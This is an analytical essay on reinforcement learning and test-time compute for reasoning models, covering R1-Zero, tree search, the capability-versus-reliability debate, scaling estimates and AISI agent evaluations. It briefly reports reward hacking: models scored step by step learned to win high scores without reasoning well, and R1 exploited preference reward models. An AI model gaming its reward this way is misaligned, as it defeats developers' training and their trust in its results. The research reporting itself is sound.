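Training makes the text of solutions with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely. Leaving aside a small reward for correct formatting, the advantages are:

| Correct solutions among the 16 | Advantage of a correct one | Advantage of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
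| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 0 | none | 0 |

A rare success has a large effect on training, but the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. If the model solves a problem in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains a correct solution about 15% of the time. If it solves the problem in 0.1% of attempts, that falls to 1.6%. Sampling 16 attempts and checking them against an answer key is a small search, which improves on the model only for problems the model sometimes solves.

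R1-Zero learned to check its work without being instructed to. Its reward depended only on the answer, but solutions in which the model paused, found an error and tried another approach were correct more often than those in which it continued with the error. Training therefore made pausing and retrying more likely. During training, R1-Zero's solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common.

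R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in 10,400 training steps. Those steps used about 5.3 million solutions, by the figures in *DeepSeek-R1*. Late in the run, the researchers doubled the maximum length of a solution to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and the length of the model's solutions jumped.

The same researchers compared long reasoning with repeated sampling. A majority vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score from 9.3% to only 13.4%, while the finished R1 scored 79.8% with one answer. They attribute the difference to independent samples being unable to build on each other, but the comparison can't establish that, because GPT-4o and R1 differ in much more than how they use extra tokens. Voting also raised R1's score, to 86.7%.

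This training is more like the policy gradient method than like expert iteration, which outperformed that method in Hex. A solution of 5,000 tokens gets a single score, and the method cannot tell which tokens were responsible for it. A tree search could in principle identify which steps were good, so DeepSeek tried that as well.

### Why tree search failed in R1

The researchers prompted the model to divide its solutions into marked steps, then ran Monte Carlo tree search over those steps with a pretrained value function. They trained both the model and the value function on the resulting answers and repeated the process, as in AlphaZero. The search could improve answers at test time, but the researchers could not get repeated training to keep improving the model.

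One obstacle was the number of branches. A chess position offers about 30 legal moves, while a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000. Most of these continuations are nonsense that the model would never write, but many of the sensible ones differ only in wording. A chess program can detect when two sequences of moves lead to the same position, whereas a search over text may explore ten paraphrases of one idea as separate branches. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, and the model then tended to get stuck on solutions that were better than similar ones but not good.

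The value function was harder still. A chess position contains everything that matters for the rest of the game, so a network can learn to judge it from millions of finished games. A partial mathematical argument is harder to judge because it may be correct but useless, or wrong but easy to repair. If the model can backtrack, a wrong step might not reduce the chance of a correct answer much. *DeepSeek-R1* reports similar trouble with rewarding individual steps, because it is hard to define a step and to tell whether it is correct. When another model scored the steps, the models being trained also learned to get high scores without reasoning well.

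The researchers say their failure does not show that these methods can't work. Formal proofs avoid part of the problem because a computer can check each step, and DeepMind's AlphaProof combines search with learning to find them. For ordinary text, though, the best-known attempt to copy AlphaZero's recipe failed at training a value function, which AlphaZero could do easily.

### Does the training add ability or only reliability?

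AlphaZero started from random play and became far stronger than any human player. Many people expected reinforcement learning to take language models beyond their starting point in the same way. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing the coverage of trained models with that of their base models, using up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

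With one attempt at each problem, the trained models did much better than the base models. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models usually overtook them in mathematics, programming and visual problems. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, only one of which the base model had not solved.

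Yue and colleagues also trained a model themselves on 2,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Training problems, one attempt | Other problems, one attempt | Other problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it could solve at all. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains such changes as a shift between strategies. In an invented example, a model tries algebra 80% of the time and a drawing 20% of the time. Algebra solves most of the training problems, so after training the model uses it 99% of the time. On a problem that algebra cannot solve and a drawing solves one time in ten, the success rate falls from 2% to 0.1%. Coverage, the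 chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds, falls from 87% to 10% on that problem, even though the model's average score across problems has risen. The paper also proves that training can expand or contract coverage, depending on the conditions.

Yue and colleagues' results are weaker evidence of a fixed limit than their conclusion suggests. In the table, most of the narrowing comes after step 150. From then on, the score rises by 16 points on training problems but only 3 on other problems, so the model was probably overfitting to a small training set. The researchers also trained models with six different algorithms for about 150 steps, and all six scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts. They also argued that the base model would have been likely to write the trained model's solutions itself, but their evidence for this comes from only two problems.

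Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. The researchers read the solutions by hand for problems that a model rarely solved. On the AIME, the base model produced at least one valid solution for five of six such problems, and the trained model did so for four of six. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) still argues that an attempt should count only if its reasoning is correct as well as its final answer, and that training does promote correct reasoning by this measure.

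Some of the gain may not come from better reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) finds that short training runs mostly teach a small model to format its answers, and that longer runs add a modest improvement in reasoning. It also examines 29 school mathematics problems that the model got right only after training. The base model solved all of them within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its single attempts were correct. These problems were therefore not far beyond its ability, and are little evidence about hard ones.

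The main reply is that most of these training runs were too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (May 2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve, while *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes how such training can constrain it. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order of the problems can determine which happens. That is plausible given how R1-Zero learned. It learned nothing from a problem when all 16 of its attempts failed, but practice on easier problems may raise a model's success rate on harder ones until some attempts succeed.

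Agents that act over several turns provide evidence against a fixed limit. *KARL* (2026) reports that training such agents raised their best result at every number of attempts and produced solutions to previously unsolved prompts, which it calls direct evidence of new capability. The evidence is suggestive, because an agent that failed every recorded attempt might still have succeeded in a thousand more, but the trained agents stayed ahead of the base model as the number of attempts grew.

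The dispute is partly about definitions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) counts an ability as new only if the base model could not solve the problem with any number of attempts. A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every possible text some probability, however tiny, so almost no ability could count as new by this standard. AlphaZero's random starting network could also have played a perfect game by luck. The useful comparison is between what the models can solve in a practical number of attempts.

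On long tasks, greater reliability can also amount to new ability. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes the task about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model completes it about once in three attempts. The base model could already do each step some of the time, but it completed the whole task too rarely to be useful.

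*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) takes a sensible middle position, arguing that reinforcement learning by itself makes rare but reachable behaviour more common, and that it creates abilities when search, interaction with an environment or new information changes what behaviour the model can reach. On this account, R1-Zero's training depended heavily on what the base model could already reach. This fits DeepSeek's first attempts with smaller models, which failed to improve on the AIME.

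### Ord's estimate of how well reinforcement learning scales

Even if the training adds ability, it may do so too slowly to matter. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argued in October 2025 that the training itself scales poorly. He attributed most of reasoning models' gains to longer reasoning at test time, which the training makes possible.

Ord began with OpenAI's chart for o1. Increasing test-time compute 100-fold raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while increasing reinforcement learning compute 100-fold raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute improved the score about half as much as a tenfold increase in test-time compute, so it had about the same effect as making the reasoning three times as long. He found roughly the same relation when he compared o1 with its successor o3, and o3 with GPT-5.

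Scaling up reinforcement learning was still worthwhile until 2025 because it used so little compute. If it starts at 1% of the compute used for the original training, a tenfold increase adds only 9% to the total. Once the two are equal, as they seemed to be for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 based on a chart from the company, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated that matching the improvement from one GPT generation would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute, which he considered infeasible.

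The million-fold figure depends on several rough estimates. Ord assumed that 1,000 times more test-time compute can replace the 100-fold increase in training compute between two generations, then squared the 1,000 because of the shallower slope. If 15 times more test-time compute replaces each tenfold increase in training compute, as Jones found, then a 100-fold increase requires 225 times more, and squaring that gives about 50,000. If the rate is 100 instead of 15, the result is 100 million. The slopes come mostly from a few mathematics and science benchmarks, and OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 chart.

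*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) provides independent evidence on the same question. After the limit on its 7-billion-parameter model rose from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the model's average response grew from 4,000 to about 6,500 tokens within 500 training steps, and its AIME score rose from 55% to 62%. At Ord's rate of 60 points per 100-fold increase in tokens, the extra length alone would account for about 6 of those 7 points. In an earlier stage of the same run, however, the 8,000-token limit first lowered the score, and 1,000 to 2,000 steps of training then restored it with shorter reasoning, so longer reasoning can't explain that improvement.

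Dividing the credit is also somewhat arbitrary, because neither change works well without the other. A base model that writes 30 times more text without training may just repeat itself, as DeepSeek's small models did. Ord acknowledges that the training unlocked the longer reasoning. His division is most useful for considering costs, since longer reasoning makes every answer more expensive.

Readers disputed Ord's broader conclusion more than his reading of the charts. He had written that gains from larger base models had also stalled. One reader replied that GPT-4.5 had scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on a software benchmark, so larger models were still improving at the expected rate. Ord answered that GPT-4.5 had impressed people far less than GPT-4 had, though he agreed the evidence was debatable. Another reader accepted the poor scaling but expected better algorithms and cheaper hardware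 to provide the equivalent of ten times more compute every 1.6 years.

Developers have kept increasing reinforcement learning since then. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from Xiaomi, states that this stage cost $2.6 million for the company's larger model and $0.9 million for its smaller one. Xiaomi increased training compute, the variety of tasks and the compute for grading, in which agents check solutions for flaws that a pass-or-fail test would miss. The company credits this with a "fundamental leap" in capability, but it is judging its own product, and the costs do not show how much of the gain would remain at a fixed length of reasoning.

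### Reasoning written by models as training data

R1's development also included a step that closely resembles expert iteration. After the first round of reinforcement learning, the researchers had the model write many solutions, kept the best and mixed them with other material to produce about 800,000 examples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that has since been updated. The model trained on these examples before a second round of reinforcement learning. In that round, DeepSeek used reward models trained on human preferences only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them with longer training.

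DeepSeek also distilled R1 by training smaller models on 800,000 examples from it. A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, while a model of the same size trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. Training on another model's reasoning can therefore add ability, but in these cases a stronger model already had that ability. The developer of the strongest model has no stronger model to distill and must get better examples from search, feedback or people.

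DeepSeek and Xiaomi have documented how they train models on their own graded attempts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google probably do something similar, since they also sell reasoning models and have the most compute for generating examples. They may also run their best models at great expense on hard problems and train each new generation on the results, but so far this is inferred only from their incentives. The R1 and MiMo results don't measure how much models would improve in each round of such a cycle, or how many rounds it could continue.

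Models can also be trained on other models' reasoning by accident. DeepSeek found many answers from OpenAI's models among the web pages it had used to train R1's base model. A solution that seems to have already been in the base model may therefore come from an earlier model's training. To test whether its method depended on such answers, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version, so reinforcement learning could elicit longer reasoning even without examples from o1 to copy.

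## What longer runs buy for reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers. An agent can use millions as it runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next. Most tests stop agents much earlier to save money. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, raised these token limits to find out how much they reduce measured performance.

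### Seven benchmarks with larger budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) tested six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt. It also included AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, with budgets of 50 and 100 million tokens, which brought the total to 12 models.

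These budgets count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. An agent rereads its history at every step, so one with a history of 100,000 tokens uses 50 million tokens in about 500 steps. When the history passed 130,000 tokens, the model wrote a summary to replace the earlier part. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the runs, the software told the model whether each answer was correct, and in the other half it only confirmed that the answer was saved. A run ended early if another model judged that three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

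A run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, even if the model could not identify which one. The scores therefore measure coverage within a run and cannot fall as the budget grows.

The table compares the largest budget in common use with the largest one tested. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
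|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software issues) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

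McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models have little left to gain on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro beyond the usual budgets. The last column suggests that this is right for SWE-Bench Pro but not for Terminal-Bench, where the budget rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving on Terminal-Bench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the main cybersecurity benchmark were still improving at 50 million. The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is less certain than it looks, because the test had only 12 problems and the gain amounts to fewer than two of them.

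On HealthBench, all six models leveled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest several possible reasons: the models may lack the medical knowledge, the grading model may not recognize better answers, or the setup may not suit the task. A model that advises a patient also can't run or test anything to check whether its first answer was wrong.

Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submissions added 25 points there when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they did not. Users rarely have such a perfect verifier, so the smaller gain is a better guide to ordinary use. Even that gain depends on someone being able to pick out the correct submission. When only the first or the last submission counted, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good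 answer with a worse one.

### What newer models gained

A newer model can score higher because it solves tasks that earlier models could not, solves the same tasks more often, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measured these three effects separately. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two runs.

More tasks came within reach on all six benchmarks analysed. Between the oldest and the newest model, the chance that a task of average difficulty was within reach rose by about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the cybersecurity tasks, 25 on Terminal-Bench and 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, but by less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks within reach, newer models also succeeded more consistently on every benchmark except HealthBench.

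Token savings were less regular. The newest model needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the cybersecurity tasks and two thirds as many on Terminal-Bench. There was no clear change on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

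On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the cybersecurity tasks, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens than older ones did. This is the most important change for the argument about search. Villalobos and Atkinson expected the amount of training that search can replace to stay constant or shrink as models grow. The larger gains suggest that it grows for these tasks, although McFadyen and colleagues did not measure training compute and so did not calculate an exchange rate between training and search. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, the gain from each tenfold increase hardly changed from one generation to the next.

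### One long run or ten short ones

The same budget can cover one long run or ten runs a tenth as long. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches by splitting the largest budget on each benchmark into shorter runs. They counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% |
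| Terminal-Bench | 66% | 72% |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% |

For HealthBench, "solved" here means scoring above the median. Splitting the budget into separate runs helped most on questions that need no tools, even at small budgets. On the other three benchmarks, ten short runs beat one long run only near the largest budget, because a tenth of a smaller budget was too little to make progress. Three of the newest models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

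*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares long runs with independent attempts on the Elo scale. If one side makes ten attempts and the other makes one, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the side with ten wins ten times out of eleven. Ten times the tokens therefore gives a lead of 400 Elo points, provided that someone can recognise the best attempt. The paper reports that several agents at first gain more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens by continuing a single run. Their gains later shrink, and in the pooled results every system falls below 400 at the largest budgets, after which the agent would do better to start again than to continue.

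### From two hours to fourteen

AISI also expresses the effect of a larger budget as a *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It uses 80% for its cybersecurity tasks. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours, and with 50 million they had one of roughly 14 hours, as AISI reports. The budget grew 20 times and the horizon 7 times. If the two follow a power law,

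horizon ∝ budget^k, with k = ln 7 / ln 20 ≈ 0.65

Doubling the horizon would then take about 2.9 times as many tokens, and using ten times as many would multiply the horizon by about 4.5. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours, which gives an exponent of 0.60.

If "roughly 2 hours" means between 1.5 and 2.5 hours, the exponent could be between 0.57 and 0.75. Two data points are also too few to tell whether the relation is a power law. If it is, and it continues to hold, a time horizon of 40 hours, or one working week, would take about 250 million tokens per task. The larger budget also makes the trend across recent models about 60% steeper, which affects forecasts based on that trend.

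A larger budget lengthens the horizon because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took the cheapest successful run for each of 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks and compared its tokens with the time a skilled person would need. It describes the relation as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, and its text and chart suggest that this means

tokens ∝ (human time)^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.0

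AISI's own examples do not fit this formula. AISI puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens and an hour-long task at millions, but with an exponent of at most 1, the hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens. The examples fit better if human time is proportional to tokens raised to the power b, in which case the hour-long task needs between 60 and about 350 times as many.

Two other results favour this reversed reading. A budget 20 times larger should make tasks 20 to 72 times longer feasible under the first formula, but only 8 to 20 times longer under the reversed one, which is closer to the factor of 7 in the horizon estimates. *Think Fast* (2026), which studies how hard a question models can answer without writing out their reasoning, also finds that the time a question takes people is proportional to the number of reasoning tokens it requires, raised to the power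 0.85, so tasks that take people ten times longer need about 15 times as many tokens. AISI describes its full paper on the subject as forthcoming, so the reversed reading is likely but not certain.

Human time predicts the tokens used on a single task much less well. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined 500 software issues and found a rank correlation of only 0.32 between experts' difficulty ratings and the tokens agents used. Almost 7% of the tasks rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's finding because AISI's tasks span a much wider range than 15 minutes to an hour, and AISI counted only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, which leaves out much of the waste.

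### Beyond the compute used in training

A model may be unable to make use of a reasoning budget much larger than any it had in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026), an essay for Forethought, calls the ability to do so *compute extrapolation*. Suppose a model never reasoned for more than 100,000 tokens on a task during training. If its answers improve only up to that length, it has ordinary test-time scaling. If they keep improving at a million tokens, it also has compute extrapolation.

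One exceptionally long training task should not change the verdict, because a model learns little from a single task. Tillman therefore measures from a level N, chosen so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use at most N FLOP each. For example, a training run might consist of a million tasks that use 10^17 FLOP each and one that uses 10^21. The large task accounts for just under 1% of the total, so N stays at 10^17.

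He describes compute extrapolation by two quantities. The *ceiling* is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. The *slope* compares the gains beyond N with what the curve below N would predict. If f is a curve fitted to the results up to N, the slope at a larger amount of compute C is the number p for which

performance at C = f(N) + p · (f(C) − f(N))

For example, suppose the model scores 60% at N and the fitted curve predicts 70% at ten times N. If the model reaches 66%, p is 0.6. A p of 1 means the old trend continues, and a p of 0 means the extra compute adds nothing. Tillman expects p to fall as compute moves further beyond N, but thinks the ceiling may be extremely high or absent in many cases.

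McLaughlin found this property missing in o1. Tillman thinks there is good evidence that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 could not use more reasoning than they had done in training. He believes developers began to overcome this limit only in the year before his essay, and perhaps only in some domains.

Public tests fit that timing. In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, by the research organisation METR, reported that all the models studied did better with more tokens, but most leveled off far below their limits. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that from November 2025, newer models could use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. R1's accuracy also jumped when DeepSeek raised the maximum length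 during training, which fits Tillman's view.

None of these results proves that newer models extrapolate, because the 10-to-50-fold increase is relative to what testers usually allow. Outsiders do not know how much compute OpenAI or Anthropic used per task in training. If they now train on tasks that take tens of millions of tokens, a model that uses 50 million in a test is working at a length it has practised. The summaries in AISI's tests may also let a model manage a very long run without ever handling an unusually long history, because each stretch between two summaries has a familiar length.

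Whether a model has compute extrapolation affects how fast capability can rise. A model that has it can improve as soon as someone pays for more tokens, while other models need more training on long tasks before a larger budget helps.

### When longer runs make answers worse

Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, are much less optimistic. They built General AgentBench, a set of 496 long tasks in programming, web research, reasoning and the use of software services. Most benchmarks give an agent only the tools for one kind of task, but General AgentBench gives it the tools for all of them, so it has to choose which to use. This change alone lowered GPT-5's average score from 60.9 to 47.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 48.4 to 45.0.

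To test longer runs, the researchers used software that told an agent to keep working whenever it tried to finish, until its history reached a set length. Accuracy usually rose at first and then leveled off or fell, though in some cases it fell from the start. On web research, the open model Qwen3-235B improved significantly with each step from 64,000 to 112,000 tokens of history, but not with the next step to 128,000.

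Results on individual tasks often switched between correct and incorrect as the budget grew. Li and colleagues think the growing history interferes with reasoning that was right earlier. Chance also plays a part, because they started a new run for each budget instead of extending the previous one.

They tried two remedies on two of the models. In one, the agent summarised its progress before each step, and in the other, GPT-5 checked the agent's work and advised it. Both raised the scores, but performance still levelled off or fell, so the researchers conclude that the plateau is an inherent limit of long runs. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they didn't test methods that compress the history, which AISI used in all of its long runs.

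When agents made four separate attempts instead of one, coverage rose by about half on average, but they often failed to choose a correct attempt when they had one. This is the selection problem from repeated sampling, except that the agents now have to judge long records of actions. GPT-5 generally did worse at judging the attempts than the models that had made them. The researchers suggest that a model understands its own work better. But their measure of self-judgment counted only correct attempts, so a model that approved everything would have had a perfect score. The models may have been more lenient towards their own attempts than GPT-5 was.

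A fall in accuracy with longer reasoning is called *inverse scaling*, and reasoning past a good answer is often called overthinking. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) argues that a longer allowance cannot hurt, because a model can still produce the shorter solution. This is true as long as the model stops when it has finished, but General AgentBench forced agents to use the whole budget, and AISI's prompt invited models to reconsider after every submission. Overthinking is then mostly a failure to recognise a finished answer, and a good verifier would prevent much of it by ending the run.

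Agents can also waste tokens when nobody forces them to continue. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, more expensive programming runs tended to be less accurate, and many of the most expensive consisted largely of repeated work. The extra tokens may not have caused the failures, since a run that is going badly tends to last longer, but a long run is still a poor sign of progress.

### Smooth averages from abrupt curves

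AISI found that overall success on its cybersecurity tasks rose by about the same amount with every doubling of the token budget. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, ICML 2026) shows, though, that the chance of success on a single task stays near zero until the budget approaches what the task needs, and then rises steeply.

A hypothetical benchmark with five tasks shows how the smooth average arises. The model needs 30,000 tokens to solve the first task, 300,000 for the second, 3 million for the third and 30 million for the fourth, and it cannot solve the fifth with any number of tokens.

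| Budget | Tasks solved | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 0% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 million | 2 | 40% |
| 10 million | 3 | 60% |
| 100 million | 4 | 80% |
| 1 billion | 4 | 80% |

The average score rises by 20 points with every tenfold increase in tokens, although no single task's score rises gradually. As with repeated sampling, the slope depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the model. Without the 30-million-token task, the same model's curve would have flattened at 10 million tokens.

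For a single task, the success curve is less steep with repeated sampling than with one long run. By the coverage formula, raising the chance of success from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many independent attempts, however hard the task is. Jorgensen and colleagues find that in a long run, the chance of success rises over a narrower range of token counts. They model the run as a random walk, in which an agent moves towards the solution in uneven steps and the unevenness partly averages out over many steps.

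*EdgeBench* (2026) found the same pattern in progress over time when it ran agents for 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. Single runs included long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks, but the average for each of the six task families followed a smooth S-shaped curve on a logarithmic time axis.

This makes it risky to predict what a model will achieve with a larger token budget. If a model never solves a task with a million tokens, it may need 3 million or be unable to solve it at all, and the failures can look the same. Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which new tasks a new model would solve. Short tests can still rank models, since 20 runs limited to a million tokens were enough to distinguish successive generations.

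### Limits of the model and limits of the test

A plateau was caused by the older model's limits if a newer model gets past it under the same rules, and by the test if changing the rules is enough to get the same model past it.

On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in AISI's study, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early, while later ones generally kept improving with the same tools and budget, so the plateaus came from limits in the models. The way failed runs ended also points to such limits. Models often kept submitting an answer after the software had marked it wrong, and this repetition ended 86% of the failed runs on FrontierMath, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam and 99% on SWE-Bench Pro. The models had stopped producing new answers with most of their tokens unused. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of failed runs used up the budget, so some of those might have succeeded with a larger one.

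On Humanity's Last Exam, the plateau depends on whether the test setup provides feedback. Opus 4 leveled off before 5 million tokens without feedback, but with feedback it was still improving at 5 million. The HealthBench plateau also depends partly on the test setup. Longer runs did not help, but ten fresh attempts included many better answers, so the models could produce better answers but lacked a way to tell which was best.

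The design of General AgentBench probably accounts for much of the leveling off, though its token budgets are closer to AISI's than they appear. Li and colleagues count the length of the history, while AISI counts every token each time the model reads it. An agent that builds up a history of 128,000 tokens over 50 equal steps has read about 3.3 million tokens. The main differences are that General AgentBench kept the whole history, did not let agents stop, and gave no credit for a correct answer that an agent later abandoned. The failure to choose among attempts is due more to the models, because a user without an answer key would face it under any rules.

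SWE-Bench Pro is the hardest benchmark to classify. Almost doubling the budget added 0.3 points, ten separate runs added about 3, and newer models solved few additional tasks. The remaining tasks may be too hard for all six models, or some may have tests that reject correct solutions, as Brown and colleagues found in an older programming benchmark. A larger budget would not overcome faulty tests, and the only way to distinguish the two explanations is to read the failed solutions.

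## From checkable problems to general capability

How far search can go outside games depends on whether answers can be checked. When o1 came out in 2024, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC puzzles, saw one conceptual limit to using ever more test-time compute on a problem: the problem must be decidable, meaning there is a definite way to tell whether an answer is correct. Many valuable tasks have no such check, or have one that takes years. The third premise therefore holds only if people can turn most important work into problems whose answers are easy to check, or if the skill models gain on checkable problems carries over to other work.

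### Three properties that make search easy

Games let a program check results cheaply, simulate or undo its moves, and get feedback quickly. Other tasks offer these advantages to different degrees.

| Task | Checking an answer | Simulating or undoing actions | Time to feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A computer accepts or rejects it | Always possible | Seconds to minutes |
| Program | Tests catch many mistakes but not all | Easy on a test machine, hard on a live database | Seconds to hours |
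| Clinical judgement | Other doctors can review it but may disagree | Treatments are often irreversible, and simulated patients are crude | Days to years |
| Business decision | Profit is a clear number with many causes | Possible for a price change, not for a new factory | Months to years |
| Research agenda | Experts judge it, often long afterwards | Researchers can repeat an experiment but not a decade | Years |

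These properties do not always go together. A drug trial gives a fairly reliable verdict, but only after years and at great expense. A clinical judgement may get quick feedback that means little, because a patient who recovers might have recovered anyway. (Longer runs stopped helping very early on the medical conversations in HealthBench, which at least fits this.)

Tasks can also move up the table by becoming easier to check. For example, when someone translates an ordinary proof into Lean, a computer can check it. Parts of a business decision, such as the spreadsheet behind it, are as checkable as any program, though someone still has to decide what the spreadsheet should calculate.

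### Proof checkers and scored programs

DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, is the mathematical system most similar to AlphaZero. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Experts first translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took AlphaProof up to three days, far longer than contestants get. During the contest, it generated variations of the problems and trained on its own proofs of them. Together with a separate system for geometry, it achieved a silver-medal score, an impressive but not superhuman result.

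AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, works on problems whose solutions can be scored rather than proved. A language model proposes changes to a program, a computer runs and scores each version, and the model then builds on the best ones. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths*, four mathematicians, including Terence Tao, examined its performance on 67 optimisation problems and found that it improved on some published results. People had to frame each problem as something to optimise and then turn the output into usable mathematics. The method does not suit questions with no number to optimise.

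### The unit-distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points on a line give n − 1 such pairs, a simple square grid gives about 2n, and a carefully scaled grid gives

n^(1 + C/log log n)

where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The best known upper limit is still about n^1.33, so the full answer remains open.

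The model was a general-purpose reasoning model, and OpenAI says it had no special training for mathematics and no outside program to search through proof strategies. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a shorter version. Their paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), reports that the model generated the mathematics in one shot and that people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the presentation. The model used the third way of solving the chess puzzle, a long chain of reasoning that contains its own exploration. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist in the group, said he would have recommended the result to a leading journal without hesitation.

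OpenAI then measured how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of test-time compute. As Understanding AI reads the chart, the internal model succeeded only about half of the time with the largest token budget. If runs are independent and someone can recognise a valid proof, at least one of two runs would succeed 75% of the time, and at least one of four 94% of the time. But OpenAI drew this curve for a problem that it already knew the model could solve. It had tried a collection of Erdős problems, and the curve doesn't show how much more compute the unsolved ones would need, or whether any amount would be enough.

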